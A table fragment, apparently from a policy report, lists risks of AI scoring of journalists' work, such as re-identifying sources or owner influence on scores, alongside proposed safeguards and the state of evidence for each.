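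| Someone combines published details to identify a source | Rereading all earlier descriptions before adding a detail | LLMs have identified people from longer texts; the check itself is untested |
| An owner or paying customer influences a score | Disclosure of owner, funding, customer and method | Standard-setting bodies already disclose much of this; no test of its effect on AI scores |
| A wrong score damages a reporter's reputation | A right to reply, independent appeals and prominent corrections | Fact-checkers have such procedures; no published results for AI scores |
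| A score penalises a reporter for protecting a source | Checking the explanation and corroboration instead of deducting points for anonymity | The best model matched 56% of justifications, and no dataset tests for missing explanations |
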